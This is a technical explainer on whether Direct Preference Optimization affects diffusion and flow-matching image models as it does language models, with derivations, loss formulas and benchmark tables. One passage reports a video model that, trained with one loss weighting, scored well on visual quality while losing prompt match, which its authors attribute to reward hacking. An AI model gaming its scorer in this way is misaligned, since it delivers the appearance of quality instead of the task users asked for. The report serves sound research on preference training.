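# Does preference optimization change diffusion models the way it changes language models?

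## How language models and diffusion models generate, and what DPO does

Preference optimization is a stage in training a generative model. People or an automatic judge compare two outputs for the same prompt and mark the better one, and an algorithm then shifts the model towards outputs like the preferred ones. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a widely used algorithm for this. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised it for language models and tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters, on three text tasks: writing film reviews with a positive tone, summarizing forum posts, and replying in a dialogue. They mentioned that it might later be used for generative models in other modalities. Researchers adapted it later that year to diffusion models, which many image and video generators use.

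Most of what researchers know about the side effects of this training comes from language models, and people who work on image and video models often assume that it applies there too. In one serious case, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, used direct preference training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model, refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a test set fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Anyone who uses preference pairs to stop an image model from producing harmful pictures would want to know whether the same thing can happen there.

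Techniques proposed for language models do not always work unchanged on diffusion models. DPO measures change against a reference model, a copy of the model that is usually frozen, and one proposal for language models was to update this copy during training. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, tried this on an image model, updating the reference model every 32 training steps, and the image model lost its ability to produce plausible pictures. The method worked only when they stopped updating the reference model once it had drifted a set distance from the original.

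There are also theoretical reasons to doubt that DPO changes both kinds of model in the same way. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes them as working by fundamentally different mechanisms. *Linear-DPO*, by a different team (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), argues that DPO is built on ranking, which suits a model that chooses among tokens but is a poor fit for one trained by regression. Both teams were proposing replacements for the existing diffusion version of DPO, so they had some interest in finding fault with it. Still, the difference in mechanism is real, and it starts with what each kind of model can compute about its own outputs.

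### The exact probability of a text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt c and the tokens written so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The sampler draws one token, appends it, and runs the network again. Models of this kind are autoregressive. The probability of a whole answer y, made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, is the product of the token probabilities:

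p(y | c) = p(y₁ | c) · p(y₂ | c, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is 0.09 and its log-probability is about −2.4. The 0.09 is the model's exact probability for that answer. The network can compute all the terms in a single pass if the text already exists.

Because every softmax sums to one, so do the probabilities of all possible answers. If training makes one answer less likely, others must become more likely by the same total amount, and researchers can look up which ones.

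### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model starts from the opposite end, with a recipe for destroying images. Let x₀ be a clean image and ε a field of random Gaussian noise of the same size. The noisy image at level t is

xₜ = αₜ · x₀ + σₜ · ε

The two coefficients follow a fixed schedule. The image is clean at t = 0. As t grows, αₜ shrinks and σₜ grows until the image is almost entirely noise. A classic schedule has 1,000 noise levels. This forward process involves no learning, and the formula gives any noise level without computing the ones in between. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) applies the same formula to a compressed version of the image instead of its pixels.

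Training consists of many small regression problems. The algorithm takes an image and its caption, picks a noise level at random, draws ε, mixes the two by the formula, and gives the result to the network, whose task is to predict ε. The loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction:

‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, c)‖²

This quantity is the denoising error, and θ stands for the network's weights. Many combinations of image and noise could have produced the same xₜ, and the prediction with the lowest average error is the average over all of them. Even a perfect denoiser's guess at the clean image is therefore blurry when the noise is heavy (Lai, Song and colleagues, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025).

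Generation therefore takes many steps. The sampler starts with pure noise. At each noise level, the network estimates the noise in the current image, and the sampler removes part of it and adds a little fresh noise to produce the image at the next lower level. Each step is a random draw from a Gaussian distribution p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c), whose mean depends on the network's prediction and whose variance is fixed by the schedule. The early steps determine the image's overall structure, and the later steps determine its fine detail.

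### Why the probability of a finished image is out of reach

The probability of one complete run of the sampler is again a product, and it looks much like the formula for text. With 1,000 levels, and leaving out the prompt:

p(x₀, x₁, …, x₁₀₀₀) = p(x₁₀₀₀) · p(x₉₉₉ | x₁₀₀₀) · … · p(x₀ | x₁)

The resemblance is misleading. A language model's choices are the text: each sequence of tokens is its own record of how it came about. A diffusion model discards everything except x₀, and a great many different noise paths could have ended in that same picture. Its probability is the total over all of them:

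p(x₀) = ∫ p(x₀, x₁, …, x₁₀₀₀) dx₁ … dx₁₀₀₀

*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, a mathematical primer from 2026, treats the whole noise path as one latent variable, meaning a quantity that belongs to the model but not to the data. A colour image of only 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, and the integral over this path has some 12 million dimensions, so nobody can evaluate it directly.

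There are two ways around this problem. One is to use the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a computable quantity that never exceeds log p(x₀). Instead of considering all the paths the model might have taken to the image, one samples noisy versions of the image with the forward formula, which takes little compute, and checks how well the model undoes each step. Apart from two terms at the ends of the path, the bound is the negative of a weighted sum of denoising errors. Low denoising error therefore means a high bound, but the exact probability remains unknown.

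The other way replaces the random sampler with a deterministic one. A trained diffusion model defines an ordinary differential equation, a rule that gives a direction and speed of movement at every point. Following it turns noise into an image without any random draws along the way. Tracking how the density changes along this path gives log p(x₀) under the deterministic sampler, up to numerical error, but takes a lot of computation. Lai and colleagues give the amount of computation as one reason why DPO in its original form fails for diffusion models, and add that gradients taken back through the whole sampling path can vanish or explode. "Intractable" here therefore means that one can compute a likelihood for a few images, but not for every pair at every step of training.

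Flow matching models usually generate deterministically. In the most common form, the noisy image lies on a straight line between the data and the noise, xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε for t from 0 to 1, and the network learns the velocity along that line, ε − x₀, again by squared error. The sampler then follows the learned velocities backwards from noise to image. *Linear-DPO* reports that recent image models such as Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Qwen-Image train this way. With Gaussian noise at one end, flow matching is essentially equivalent to standard diffusion, so from here on "diffusion model" covers both unless the difference matters. It matters at one point for DPO, because a deterministic step has no probability to put into a loss. Li and colleagues had to rewrite the sampler as a random process with the same intermediate distributions before they could apply DPO.

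### DPO in four steps

The derivation begins with a reward function r(c, y) that scores an output y for a prompt c. This function is unknown, and it represents whatever determines people's preferences.

The first step is to say what good training would achieve. It should raise the average reward of the model's outputs without moving the model too far from the reference model p_ref:

maximize: average reward − β · KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref)

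The KL divergence is the average of log(p_θ / p_ref) over the trained model's outputs. It is zero when the two models' distributions are identical and grows as they become less alike. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward is accurate only near the outputs on which it was fitted, and without the penalty the model may collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

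Second, this problem has an exact solution. For each prompt the best possible model is

p_opt(y | c) = p_ref(y | c) · exp(r(c, y) / β) / Z(c)

where Z(c) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute p_opt into the objective. It becomes β · log Z(c) − β · KL(p_θ ‖ p_opt), and since a KL divergence is never negative, the maximum lies where p_θ equals p_opt. The solution reweights the reference model: every output keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. β decides how violent the reweighting is. At β = 1, an output with a reward one point higher than another's gains on it by a factor of about 2.7. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000.

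The formula is no use for training as it stands, because Z(c) is a sum over every possible output. The third step turns the formula around and solves it for the reward:

r(c, y) = β · log(p_opt(y | c) / p_ref(y | c)) + β · log Z(c)

On this reading, any model defines a reward function, the one for which that model is optimal. The first term is the implicit reward, which is high for outputs that the trained model makes more likely than the reference model did. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function differs from some implicit reward only by a constant for each prompt, so the two lead to the same preferences and the same optimal model.

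Fourth comes the link to human judgements, the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a rater prefers output y_w to output y_l as

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(c, y_w) − r(c, y_l))

where σ, written without an index to keep it apart from the noise coefficient σₜ, is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference counts, so the term with Z(c), which is the same for both outputs, cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, the negative log-probability of the rater's actual choice:

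loss = −log σ( β · log(p_θ(y_w | c) / p_ref(y_w | c)) − β · log(p_θ(y_l | c) / p_ref(y_l | c)) )

Each training step pushes up the log-probability of the preferred output and pushes down that of the dispreferred one. The push is stronger the more the implicit reward favors the dispreferred output. It starts at half its maximum, because the trained model and the reference model are then identical, and weakens as the implicit reward comes to favor the preferred output. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

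The DPO loss has no explicit KL penalty. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the constraint enters implicitly through the reference model, and the loss evaluates the ratio to that model only at the outputs in the data. The loss also depends only on the difference between how much the two outputs' log-probabilities have changed from the reference model's. It is the same whether the preferred output's log-probability rises by 10 while the other's doesn't change, or the preferred output's falls by 5 while the other's falls by 15.

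The loss also contains four log-probabilities of complete outputs, two from each model. These can be computed exactly and quickly for text, but they are intractable for images, so the diffusion version of DPO replaces them with denoising errors.

### DPO and online reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is an older way to reach the same goal. It usually starts from a model already fine-tuned on good examples. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the human comparisons. The generator then produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the generator to score higher, subject to the KL penalty. At the time of the DPO paper, the usual algorithm for language models was proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the two methods by how they use the human data: RLHF uses it to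 train a reward model, which then guides the generator's training, whereas DPO trains the generator on it directly.

In their original tests, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO. On the film reviews, where a sentiment classifier served as the true reward, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at the same distance from the reference model, even when PPO had access to the true reward. On the forum posts, GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, and human raters comparing the two methods directly chose DPO 58% of the time. The models were small by later standards. On the dialogue task, performance declined slightly late in training, and the team could not say whether this was overoptimization, which means training past the point where it helps.

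In theory, the two methods have the same optimum, but they learn from different data and their side effects can differ. This kind of reinforcement learning is online, meaning the model keeps generating new outputs during training. If it produces one that the reward model overrates, further training reinforces the mistake. Basic DPO is offline and trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, which may or may not come from the model itself. Training also changes the probabilities of outputs outside those pairs, which are never scored.

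When a diffusion model generates an image during training, the whole noise path can be recorded, and with a random sampler the probability of each step is given by a Gaussian formula. Online training can therefore use these step probabilities and doesn't need p(x₀), the likelihood of the finished image. Offline DPO receives finished images without their paths, so the missing likelihood is a much bigger problem for it than for online reinforcement learning. Results from one method are therefore only indirect evidence about the other.

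Kang and colleagues divide the work on images into fine-tuning with a reward model, such as PickScore or ImageReward, which predict human ratings of pictures, and preference optimization without one. They add that reward models often lead to overoptimization. Most of the evidence on overoptimization comes from the first group, so it matters which method produced each finding.

### Four levels of comparison

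To say that two models change "in the same way" can mean at least four things.

The first is the objective, meaning whether the two losses have the same form and the same optimum. A mathematical derivation can settle this. *Linear-DPO*, for instance, derives a single formula that covers diffusion and flow matching. The formula is a logistic loss on the difference between two squared errors, each measured relative to the reference model's error. It has the same general form as the DPO loss above, but with different quantities.

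Training dynamics are how measurable quantities change as the loss goes down: whether the preferred sample becomes more or less likely, and which parts of the output or the generating process change most. Researchers can measure these changes using exact probabilities in a language model, but they have to infer them from denoising errors in a diffusion model.

The outputs are easier to compare because the comparison requires only samples from the trained model on ordinary prompts, not likelihoods. People or automatic metrics can rate these samples for quality and variety, but those terms mean different things for text and images.

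The fourth level is behaviour under pressure, which is how the model responds to unsafe requests, to training on wrong labels, or to later training meant to undo the earlier training. It includes the drop in refusals that Razin and colleagues found. This level matters most for safety, and for image models it is the hardest to infer from the other three.

Even in one small language model, a preferred answer can lose probability with or without a change in the reply's meaning. In one set of experiments, Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B on single prompts with one-word answers. When "Yes" was preferred to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.96 to 0.27, but the tokens with notable gains were variants of "yes" with a leading space, so the meaning of the reply hardly changed. When "No" was preferred to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens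 that gained probability.

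## From likelihood to denoising error: the Diffusion-DPO objective

Bram Wallace and colleagues introduced Diffusion-DPO in 2023. It keeps DPO's logistic loss but replaces the language version's log-probabilities with denoising errors. The derivation takes five substitutions, each of which loses something. Li and colleagues restate the derivation in the 2025 paper that proposes Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization (DMPO), and *Linear-DPO* restates it with flow matching added.

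### Five substitutions

The KL penalty changes first. It ought to limit how far the distribution of finished pictures moves from the reference model's, but nobody can compute that distance. Diffusion-DPO limits the movement of whole noise paths instead. With T noise levels:

maximize: average reward − β · KL( p_θ(x₀, …, x_T | c) ‖ p_ref(x₀, …, x_T | c) )

The divergence between the two models' paths equals the divergence between their finished pictures plus the average divergence between their paths to the same picture, so it is never smaller than the divergence between finished pictures. In theory, using the path divergence instead doesn't change the optimum if the reward depends only on the finished picture. The exact solution multiplies the probability of every path by the exp(r/β) of the picture it ends in, and summing over paths gives the same optimum as before. But a real network may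 be unable to represent that solution, and until training reaches it, the paths matter. Averaged over the trained model's paths to one picture, the log-ratio of the path probabilities is the picture's own log-ratio plus a term that grows as the two models' paths to that picture diverge, so a picture's implicit reward can rise without the picture becoming more likely.

From here the derivation runs as it did for text and gives

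loss = −log σ( β · average of [ log(p_θ(path_w) / p_ref(path_w)) − log(p_θ(path_l) / p_ref(path_l)) ] )

where path_w ends in the preferred picture and path_l in the dispreferred one. The average runs over the paths by which the trained model could have produced them. The probability of a path is a product of Gaussian steps, so each log-ratio is a sum over T steps. The starting noise has the same distribution in both models and cancels.

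The average is still inside the logistic function, so computing the loss for one pair would require complete paths. Jensen's inequality avoids this. Because −log σ is convex, its value at an average is never larger than the average of its values. Moving the average outside therefore gives an upper bound on the loss, which training can lower one noise level at a time. The bound can be loose. Suppose the quantity inside σ is 4 at one noise level and −2 at another. The average is 1, and the loss at 1 is 0.31. The average of the two separate losses is 1.07, almost all of it from the level at −2. Under the original loss, this pair would be mostly settled, whereas the new loss still has a large gradient at the level where the order is wrong. This is a little like comparing two language model answers token by token instead of as wholes.

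The next obstacle is the paths themselves. Nobody can easily sample the routes by which a model might have arrived at a given picture, and these routes change during training. Diffusion-DPO takes noisy versions of the picture from the forward process instead, which requires only the mixing formula. Given the clean picture x₀ and its noisy version xₜ, the forward process also determines a Gaussian distribution for xₜ₋₁, and the derivation compares each model's denoising step with that distribution. If all the Gaussians have the same variance, the KL divergence between any two is the squared distance between their means, divided by twice the variance. The means differ only through the noise prediction, so what remains is

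average log-ratio at level t = λ(t) · ( reference model's denoising error − trained model's denoising error )

where λ(t) is a weight that depends only on the noise level. Here the denoising error finally enters the loss.

Summed over all levels, the right-hand side is the difference between the two models' ELBOs. Each ELBO is lower than the log-probability it replaces by an unknown amount, so their difference can be higher or lower than the true difference in log-probabilities. The loss is therefore no longer an upper bound on the loss before Jensen's inequality was applied. *Linear-DPO* and *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) switch to the forward process first and then apply Jensen's inequality. They reach the same formula, but it is an upper bound on a loss that is already approximate. The size of the approximation error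 in practice has to be measured.

With a perfect denoiser and very small steps, the forward paths and the model's own paths would match. Preference training changes the model but not the forward process, so paths that match well at the start may not match later. A variant called D3PO avoids the swap by taking the noisy images from the model's own reverse process, according to the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024). This works for images the model has just generated, but photographs and images from other models don't come with such a path.

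Training then draws one noise level at random for each pair to represent all T of them, so a factor T appears in front of β. Because the average is already outside the logistic function, the single draw gives the right gradient on average, as Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also note in *Diffusion-SDPO*. But it also adds variance, since one draw can rank a pair the wrong way round even if the model ranks it correctly over most noise levels. One way to limit this variance is to add the same noise at the same level to both pictures, so that part of the randomness affects both errors alike. This method is described in *Diffusion-DPO* (2026), part of the documentation for the VeRL-Omni training library. The formula in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) instead has separate noise for each picture.

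Finally, Diffusion-DPO replaces the weight λ(t) with a constant. The derivation in *Linear-DPO* gives a weight of g²(t)/(2σₜ²), where g²(t) is the variance of the random part of the step. With common schedules, this weight is far larger at the lowest noise levels, where σₜ is small, than at other levels. Ordinary diffusion training drops a similar weight because doing so improves the samples, and Diffusion-DPO does the same. But with a constant weight, the sum of errors is no longer an ELBO. The constant, T and β merge into one number, β̄, which no longer corresponds directly to the strength of the KL penalty.

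### The formula and its gradient

Write e_θ(x) for the trained model's denoising error on a noisy version of x, and e_ref(x) for the reference model's error on the same noisy version. The Diffusion-DPO loss is

loss = −log σ( −β̄ · Δ )

Δ = [ e_θ(x_w) − e_ref(x_w) ] − [ e_θ(x_l) − e_ref(x_l) ]

The extra minus sign is needed because a low error takes the place of a high probability. Δ is zero at the start of training and becomes negative when the trained model's error, relative to the reference model's, is lower on the preferred picture than on the dispreferred one.

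Differentiating gives

gradient = β̄ · σ(β̄Δ) · ∇[ e_θ(x_w) − e_θ(x_l) ]

The reference model's errors don't depend on the weights being trained, so they affect only the factor multiplying the gradient. Apart from that factor, the update does gradient descent on the denoising error for the preferred picture, as in ordinary training, and gradient ascent on the error for the dispreferred one.

Denoising errors, unlike a language model's probabilities, don't have to add up to a fixed total. Raising the error on a noisy picture makes the network's prediction for it worse, but the loss doesn't determine what the new prediction will be or which pictures the sampler will then produce.

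Suppose β̄ is 2500 and the reference model's errors are 0.100 on the preferred picture and 0.120 on the dispreferred one. The table gives the loss and the factor β̄σ(β̄Δ) for several possible training outcomes.

| | Error on preferred | Error on dispreferred | Δ | Loss | Weight on the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1000 | 0.1200 | 0 | 0.693 | 1250 |
| Intended change | 0.0995 | 0.1205 | −0.001 | 0.079 | 190 |
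| Both errors rise | 0.1005 | 0.1215 | −0.001 | 0.079 | 190 |
| Wrong direction | 0.1005 | 0.1195 | +0.001 | 2.579 | 2310 |

In the intended case, the push has lost 85% of its strength after the errors have moved by half a percent or less. The loss is the same when both errors rise, as long as the dispreferred picture's error rises more. Fu and colleagues observed both errors rising in this way during training.

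The table also shows how β̄ can limit the model's drift even though the loss has no explicit penalty. A larger β̄ makes the initial push stronger, but the push fades after a smaller change in the errors. The logistic factor falls to 0.1 when Δ reaches about −0.0009 at β̄ = 2500, and about −0.009 at β̄ = 250. In the DMPO paper's experiments, which used a loss with the same Δ inside a different function, quality rose and then fell as β grew. The paper's explanation is the usual one for a KL penalty, that too little leaves a pure reward objective and too much keeps the model from adapting.

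### The flow-matching form

For a flow matching model, the same formula holds with velocity errors in place of noise errors: e_θ(x) becomes ‖v − v_θ(xₜ, t, c)‖², where v is the true velocity. The difficulty is the weight. On the straight line between picture and noise, the squared error in the noise equals (1 − t)² times the squared error in the velocity. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) uses this identity to convert the Diffusion-DPO loss into one called Flow-DPO, and the conversion turns a constant β into β(1 − t)². *Linear-DPO* starts from a randomized sampler and arrives at a different weight:

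(βT / 2g²(t)) · (1 + g²(t)(1 − t) / 2t)²

This depends on g(t), the amount of randomness that the sampler adds. A flow matching model normally adds none, so g(t) is a free choice, and the derivation doesn't determine a single correct weight. Both papers use a constant in practice.

The video paper tested this choice on an internal text-to-video model with 1 billion parameters. An automatic scorer called VideoReward labelled the training pairs and judged the results. When the labels covered only how well a video matched its prompt, the constant weight beat the original model on 84.5% of difficult prompts, and the derived weight on 71.8%. The gap was much larger when the labels combined visual quality, motion and prompt match. On general prompts, the model trained with the derived weight then won on prompt match only 28.1% of the time, against 68.3% with the constant weight. It still scored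 very well on visual quality and motion, which the team attributed to reward hacking. The team suggests that the derived weight did worse because it varies across noise levels, which makes training uneven when one network has to serve all of them.

The same video paper presented Flow-DPO in January 2025, sixteen months before *Linear-DPO*, which undercuts *Linear-DPO*'s claim that earlier preference work had not discussed flow matching. *DenseDPO* (2025) had also extended Flow-DPO to labels for separate segments of a video, each marked as better, worse or tied. This is possible because a squared error is a sum over parts of the output, much as a text's log-probability is a sum over tokens.

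### The case against the logistic weight

Linear-DPO, published in May 2026, is the most direct challenge so far to the idea that DPO's loss suits diffusion models. It makes three criticisms of the factor β̄σ(β̄Δ).

β̄ is far larger than the values used for language models, and can be 2500 with T = 1000. According to the paper, this makes the weight volatile and the updates too large, so existing methods need learning rates of around 10⁻⁸ and gradient clipping. β̄ also sets both how quickly the push fades and how large the gradient is, so tuning one changes the other.

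The objection most relevant to comparing the two kinds of model is that a vanishing gradient suits language models better than diffusion models. In language, the paper argues, DPO widens the gap between the chosen and rejected tokens, and it is fine for the gradient to vanish once the gap is wide enough. A diffusion model learns by regression and improves through many small corrections. Even a picture that the model already ranks correctly can have a badly drawn hand, which stays uncorrected if the weight vanishes early. The paper calls this "pseudo-convergence".

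This argument is partly right, but the contrast between ranking and regression seems overstated. DPO's logistic function comes from the Bradley-Terry model of human choices, which has nothing to do with tokens, and the people who labelled the image pairs were ranking too. A correctly ranked text can also still have faults. The two networks do learn to reduce different kinds of error, but only experiments can settle whether regression needs longer training.

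Fu and colleagues also point out that the logistic factor multiplies the gradients of both pictures equally, so for a single pair it changes the length of the step but not its direction. A different weighting function can therefore only change how much influence different pairs and noise levels have during training. It cannot by itself prevent the ascent on the dispreferred picture's denoising error from harming the preferred picture.

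### Is β̄ really so large?

The claim about β̄ depends on whether the code sums or averages the denoising error. The formulas write the error as a squared norm, which is a sum over all the numbers in the prediction, but a program can take the mean instead. *Linear-DPO* doesn't state which of the two its β̄ multiplies. The pseudo-code for Flow-DPO in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* uses the sum. Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers for a 512 by 512 pixel image. The sum is therefore 16,384 times the mean.

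The published settings make much more sense if the error is averaged rather than summed. The noise has a variance of one, so a network that always predicted zero would have a mean error of about 1. A mean error of 0.1 corresponds to a sum of about 1,638. If β̄ = 2500 multiplied the sum, changing the sum by one part in 100,000 would shift the argument of the logistic function by about 41. Nearly every pair would then get either the full weight or none, so the exact shape of the function would hardly matter.

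The β values in the DMPO paper also suggest a mean error, which would require a larger β as the latent grows. The paper uses a β of 2000 for SD1.5 and 6000 for the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), whose latent has 65,536 numbers at its usual resolution of 1024 by 1024 pixels. Dividing each β by the size of its model's latent gives similar values, 0.12 and 0.09.

If the errors are means, a β̄ of 2500 applied to the mean is equivalent to 2500 / 16,384, or about 0.15, applied to the sum. The sum is the fair comparison because a text's log-probability is also a sum, over its tokens. A comment in PyTorch's DPO code for language models gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range for β, so most of the apparent gap between the two fields would be a difference in units.

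The agreement is only rough. β multiplies a log-probability in text but a squared error here, and Diffusion-DPO replaced the weight that should convert between them with a constant. Conventions also vary. The pseudo-code for Flow-DPO and DenseDPO multiplies β by one half, as does VeRL-Omni's formula. VeRL-Omni's default β is 2000, but its example recipe for Qwen-Image, a flow matching model, uses 100. Values of β may therefore be hard to compare across image papers, and even harder to compare with those from language papers.

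The complaint about tiny learning rates doesn't depend on the units, since 1250 is a large factor compared with the factor of 1 in ordinary fine-tuning. But a large β̄ evidently doesn't force tiny learning rates in every setup. The DMPO paper reports a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ with β = 2000, even though its loss at the start of training is more than twice as steep in β̄Δ as the logistic one. *Linear-DPO* itself trains with AdamW, an optimizer that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so a constant factor mostly cancels.

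### What Linear-DPO changes

The method removes β̄ from in front of the weight and leaves it only inside. The weight then never exceeds 1, and training can use the learning rate of ordinary fine-tuning, here 5 × 10⁻⁶. A straight line replaces the logistic function:

weight = 0.2 · β̄Δ + 0.5, clipped to lie between η and 1

The floor η is a small constant, so the push never falls to zero. A value of 0.01 worked best in the paper's tests, and performance dropped when η was too large.

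The paper describes this weight as more sustained than the logistic one. The formulas support that only in part:

| β̄Δ | Logistic weight σ(β̄Δ) | Linear weight with η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| −2.5 | 0.076 | 0.01 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.01 |
| −6 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Between about −1.8 and −4.6, the linear weight is smaller than the logistic one. In the worked example with β̄ = 2500 and Δ = −0.001, it would already be at its floor. Two other changes do more to sustain the push. One is a lower β̄. After searching between 100 and 2000, the team settled on 250 for SD1.5 and 500 for the other two models. At 250, the same Δ gives a linear weight of 0.45 and a logistic weight of 0.44, so the choice of function hardly matters there.

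The other is a moving reference model. After each step, Linear-DPO updates the reference weights to γ times their old value plus (1 − γ) times the current model's. With the best setting, γ = 0.995, the reference is roughly an average of the last 200 steps. As the reference gets closer to the trained model, Δ shrinks back towards zero and the weight returns to about a half. Faster updates, with γ at 0.9 or 0.99, did worse than a fixed reference, which fits Kang and colleagues' experience with abrupt updates. The KL penalty in the derivation limits the distance from a fixed model, so moving the reference in effect removes that constraint, and how far the model drifts from its starting point depends largely on when training stops. The team picked the checkpoint that performed best.

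### How well it works

*Linear-DPO* reports results on SD1.5, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3-Medium), which uses flow matching. The first two were trained on Pick-a-Pic v2, a standard set of 851,293 human comparisons between generated pictures. SD3-Medium was trained on 210,008 comparisons from a newer set, HPDv3, filtered to keep only real images and pictures from stronger models. The table shows the average score from HPSv3, a model that predicts human ratings, on 400 test prompts from the HPDv2 benchmark.

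| | SD1.5 | SDXL | SD3-Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.39 | 10.61 | 12.18 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred pictures only | 10.06 | 10.23 | 11.99 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 7.12 | 11.29 | 12.84 |
| Linear-DPO | 11.09 | 11.36 | 13.62 |

The gain over Diffusion-DPO is very large on SD1.5, but plain fine-tuning on the preferred pictures also beats Diffusion-DPO there by a wide margin. Many of those pictures came from models better than SD1.5, so a method that learns more from them should do well, whatever its weighting function. SDXL is a stricter test because plain fine-tuning makes it worse. On SDXL, the new method beats Diffusion-DPO by only 0.07 points on these prompts and trails it by 0.002 on PartiPrompts, a benchmark of 1,632 prompts. If the logistic weight stopped training too early, we would expect a clearer gain on SDXL.

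On SD3-Medium, Linear-DPO's images had higher HPSv3 scores than Diffusion-DPO's for 64.3% of 2,532 prompts. The figure was 56.7% for PickScore and 50.2%, essentially no difference, for CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. HPSv3 comes from the same project as the HPDv3 training data, so it may favor a model trained on those comparisons. All three scores are automatic, and the paper shows sample images but reports no human ratings.

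The choice of data affected scores more than the choice of loss. SD3-Medium scored 12.18 before preference training. Training it with Linear-DPO on Pick-a-Pic v2 lowered the score to 11.84, while training on the full HPDv3 set raised it to 12.46 and on the selected subset to 13.62. With Diffusion-DPO, the scores on the same three sets were 11.59, 12.31 and 13.27. Linear-DPO scored 0.15 to 0.35 points higher than Diffusion-DPO on each set, while switching from Pick-a-Pic v2 to the selected subset added about 1.7 points with either method.

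In a separate test of weighting functions on part of Pick-a-Pic v2, a linear function reached a higher PickScore than the logistic function and two asymmetric alternatives. This is the most direct evidence for the linear weight itself, but scores in these small runs also varied for other reasons. On SD1.5, PickScore fell from 0.2164 at β̄ = 250 to 0.2141 at 500, then rose to 0.2157 at 1000, rather than following a smooth curve with a clear peak.

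### Other replacements for the same weight

Other teams have also removed the logistic weight, but for different reasons. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, see the main problem as overfitting, which is nearly the opposite of stopping too early. They trained a small network on points from eight clusters, half of them marked as preferred. With Diffusion-DPO, the network missed the ideal distribution, and it overfitted and collapsed if training went on too long.

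Jiang and colleagues use the ordinary denoising loss to fine-tune one copy of the model on the preferred pictures and another on the dispreferred ones. At each sampling step, they add the difference between the two copies' predictions, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the original model's prediction. They show that this amounts to removing the logistic weight from the DPO gradient, so every pair counts equally throughout training. Because both copies only minimize their loss, the method avoids the instability that equal weighting could cause if a model were trained to increase its loss on the dispreferred pictures. On SD1.5 and SDXL, Jiang and colleagues report higher reward scores and more varied pictures than with Diffusion-DPO.

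The loss in Wang and colleagues' method, Diffusion LAIR, limits the push further. It uses a group of N pictures for one prompt. A reward model scores them, a softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and each picture's weight w is its share minus 1/N. The loss rewards an improvement in denoising error over the reference model in proportion to w, and penalizes the square of that improvement. With a penalty of strength κ, the best improvement for each picture is N·w / (2κ).

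The logistic loss has no such stopping point because it keeps falling as Δ becomes more negative. Linear-DPO has none either, because its floor maintains a small push. Diffusion LAIR gives each picture its own finite target. At the optimum, a picture with an above-average share has a lower error than under the reference model, whereas DPO fixes only the difference between the two pictures. Wang and colleagues also report better results than earlier methods on SD1.5 and SDXL. The logistic weight is evidently not the best choice for diffusion models, but methods that prolong the push and methods that cap it have both beaten Diffusion-DPO, so these results don't establish that the logistic weight fades too soon.

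## How accurate the substitute for likelihood is

Diffusion-DPO uses denoising errors in place of log-probabilities, and this substitute can be inaccurate for three reasons. The ELBO differs from the true log-probability by an unknown amount (bias), training samples only a few noise levels (variance), and the constant weight on the errors differs from the ELBO's own weighting (reweighting). *DEFLECT* (2026), which applies DPO to a robot-control model, distinguishes the expected loss, the interpretation of that loss as a bound, and the estimate used in training, and doesn't equate the loss with the exact log-probability.

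### Which errors cancel

DPO needs only a difference of differences: how much training has changed the preferred picture's log-probability, minus how much it has changed the dispreferred one's. Write gap_θ(x) for the amount by which the ELBO falls short of log p_θ(x). Then

ELBO-based difference = true difference − { [gap_θ(x_w) − gap_ref(x_w)] − [gap_θ(x_l) − gap_ref(x_l)] }

The two models are identical at the start of training, so the braces contain zero however large the gaps are. Later, anything that widens the gap equally for both models cancels, as does any change in the gap that is the same for both pictures. The remaining error is the difference between how much training has changed the gap for one picture and for the other.

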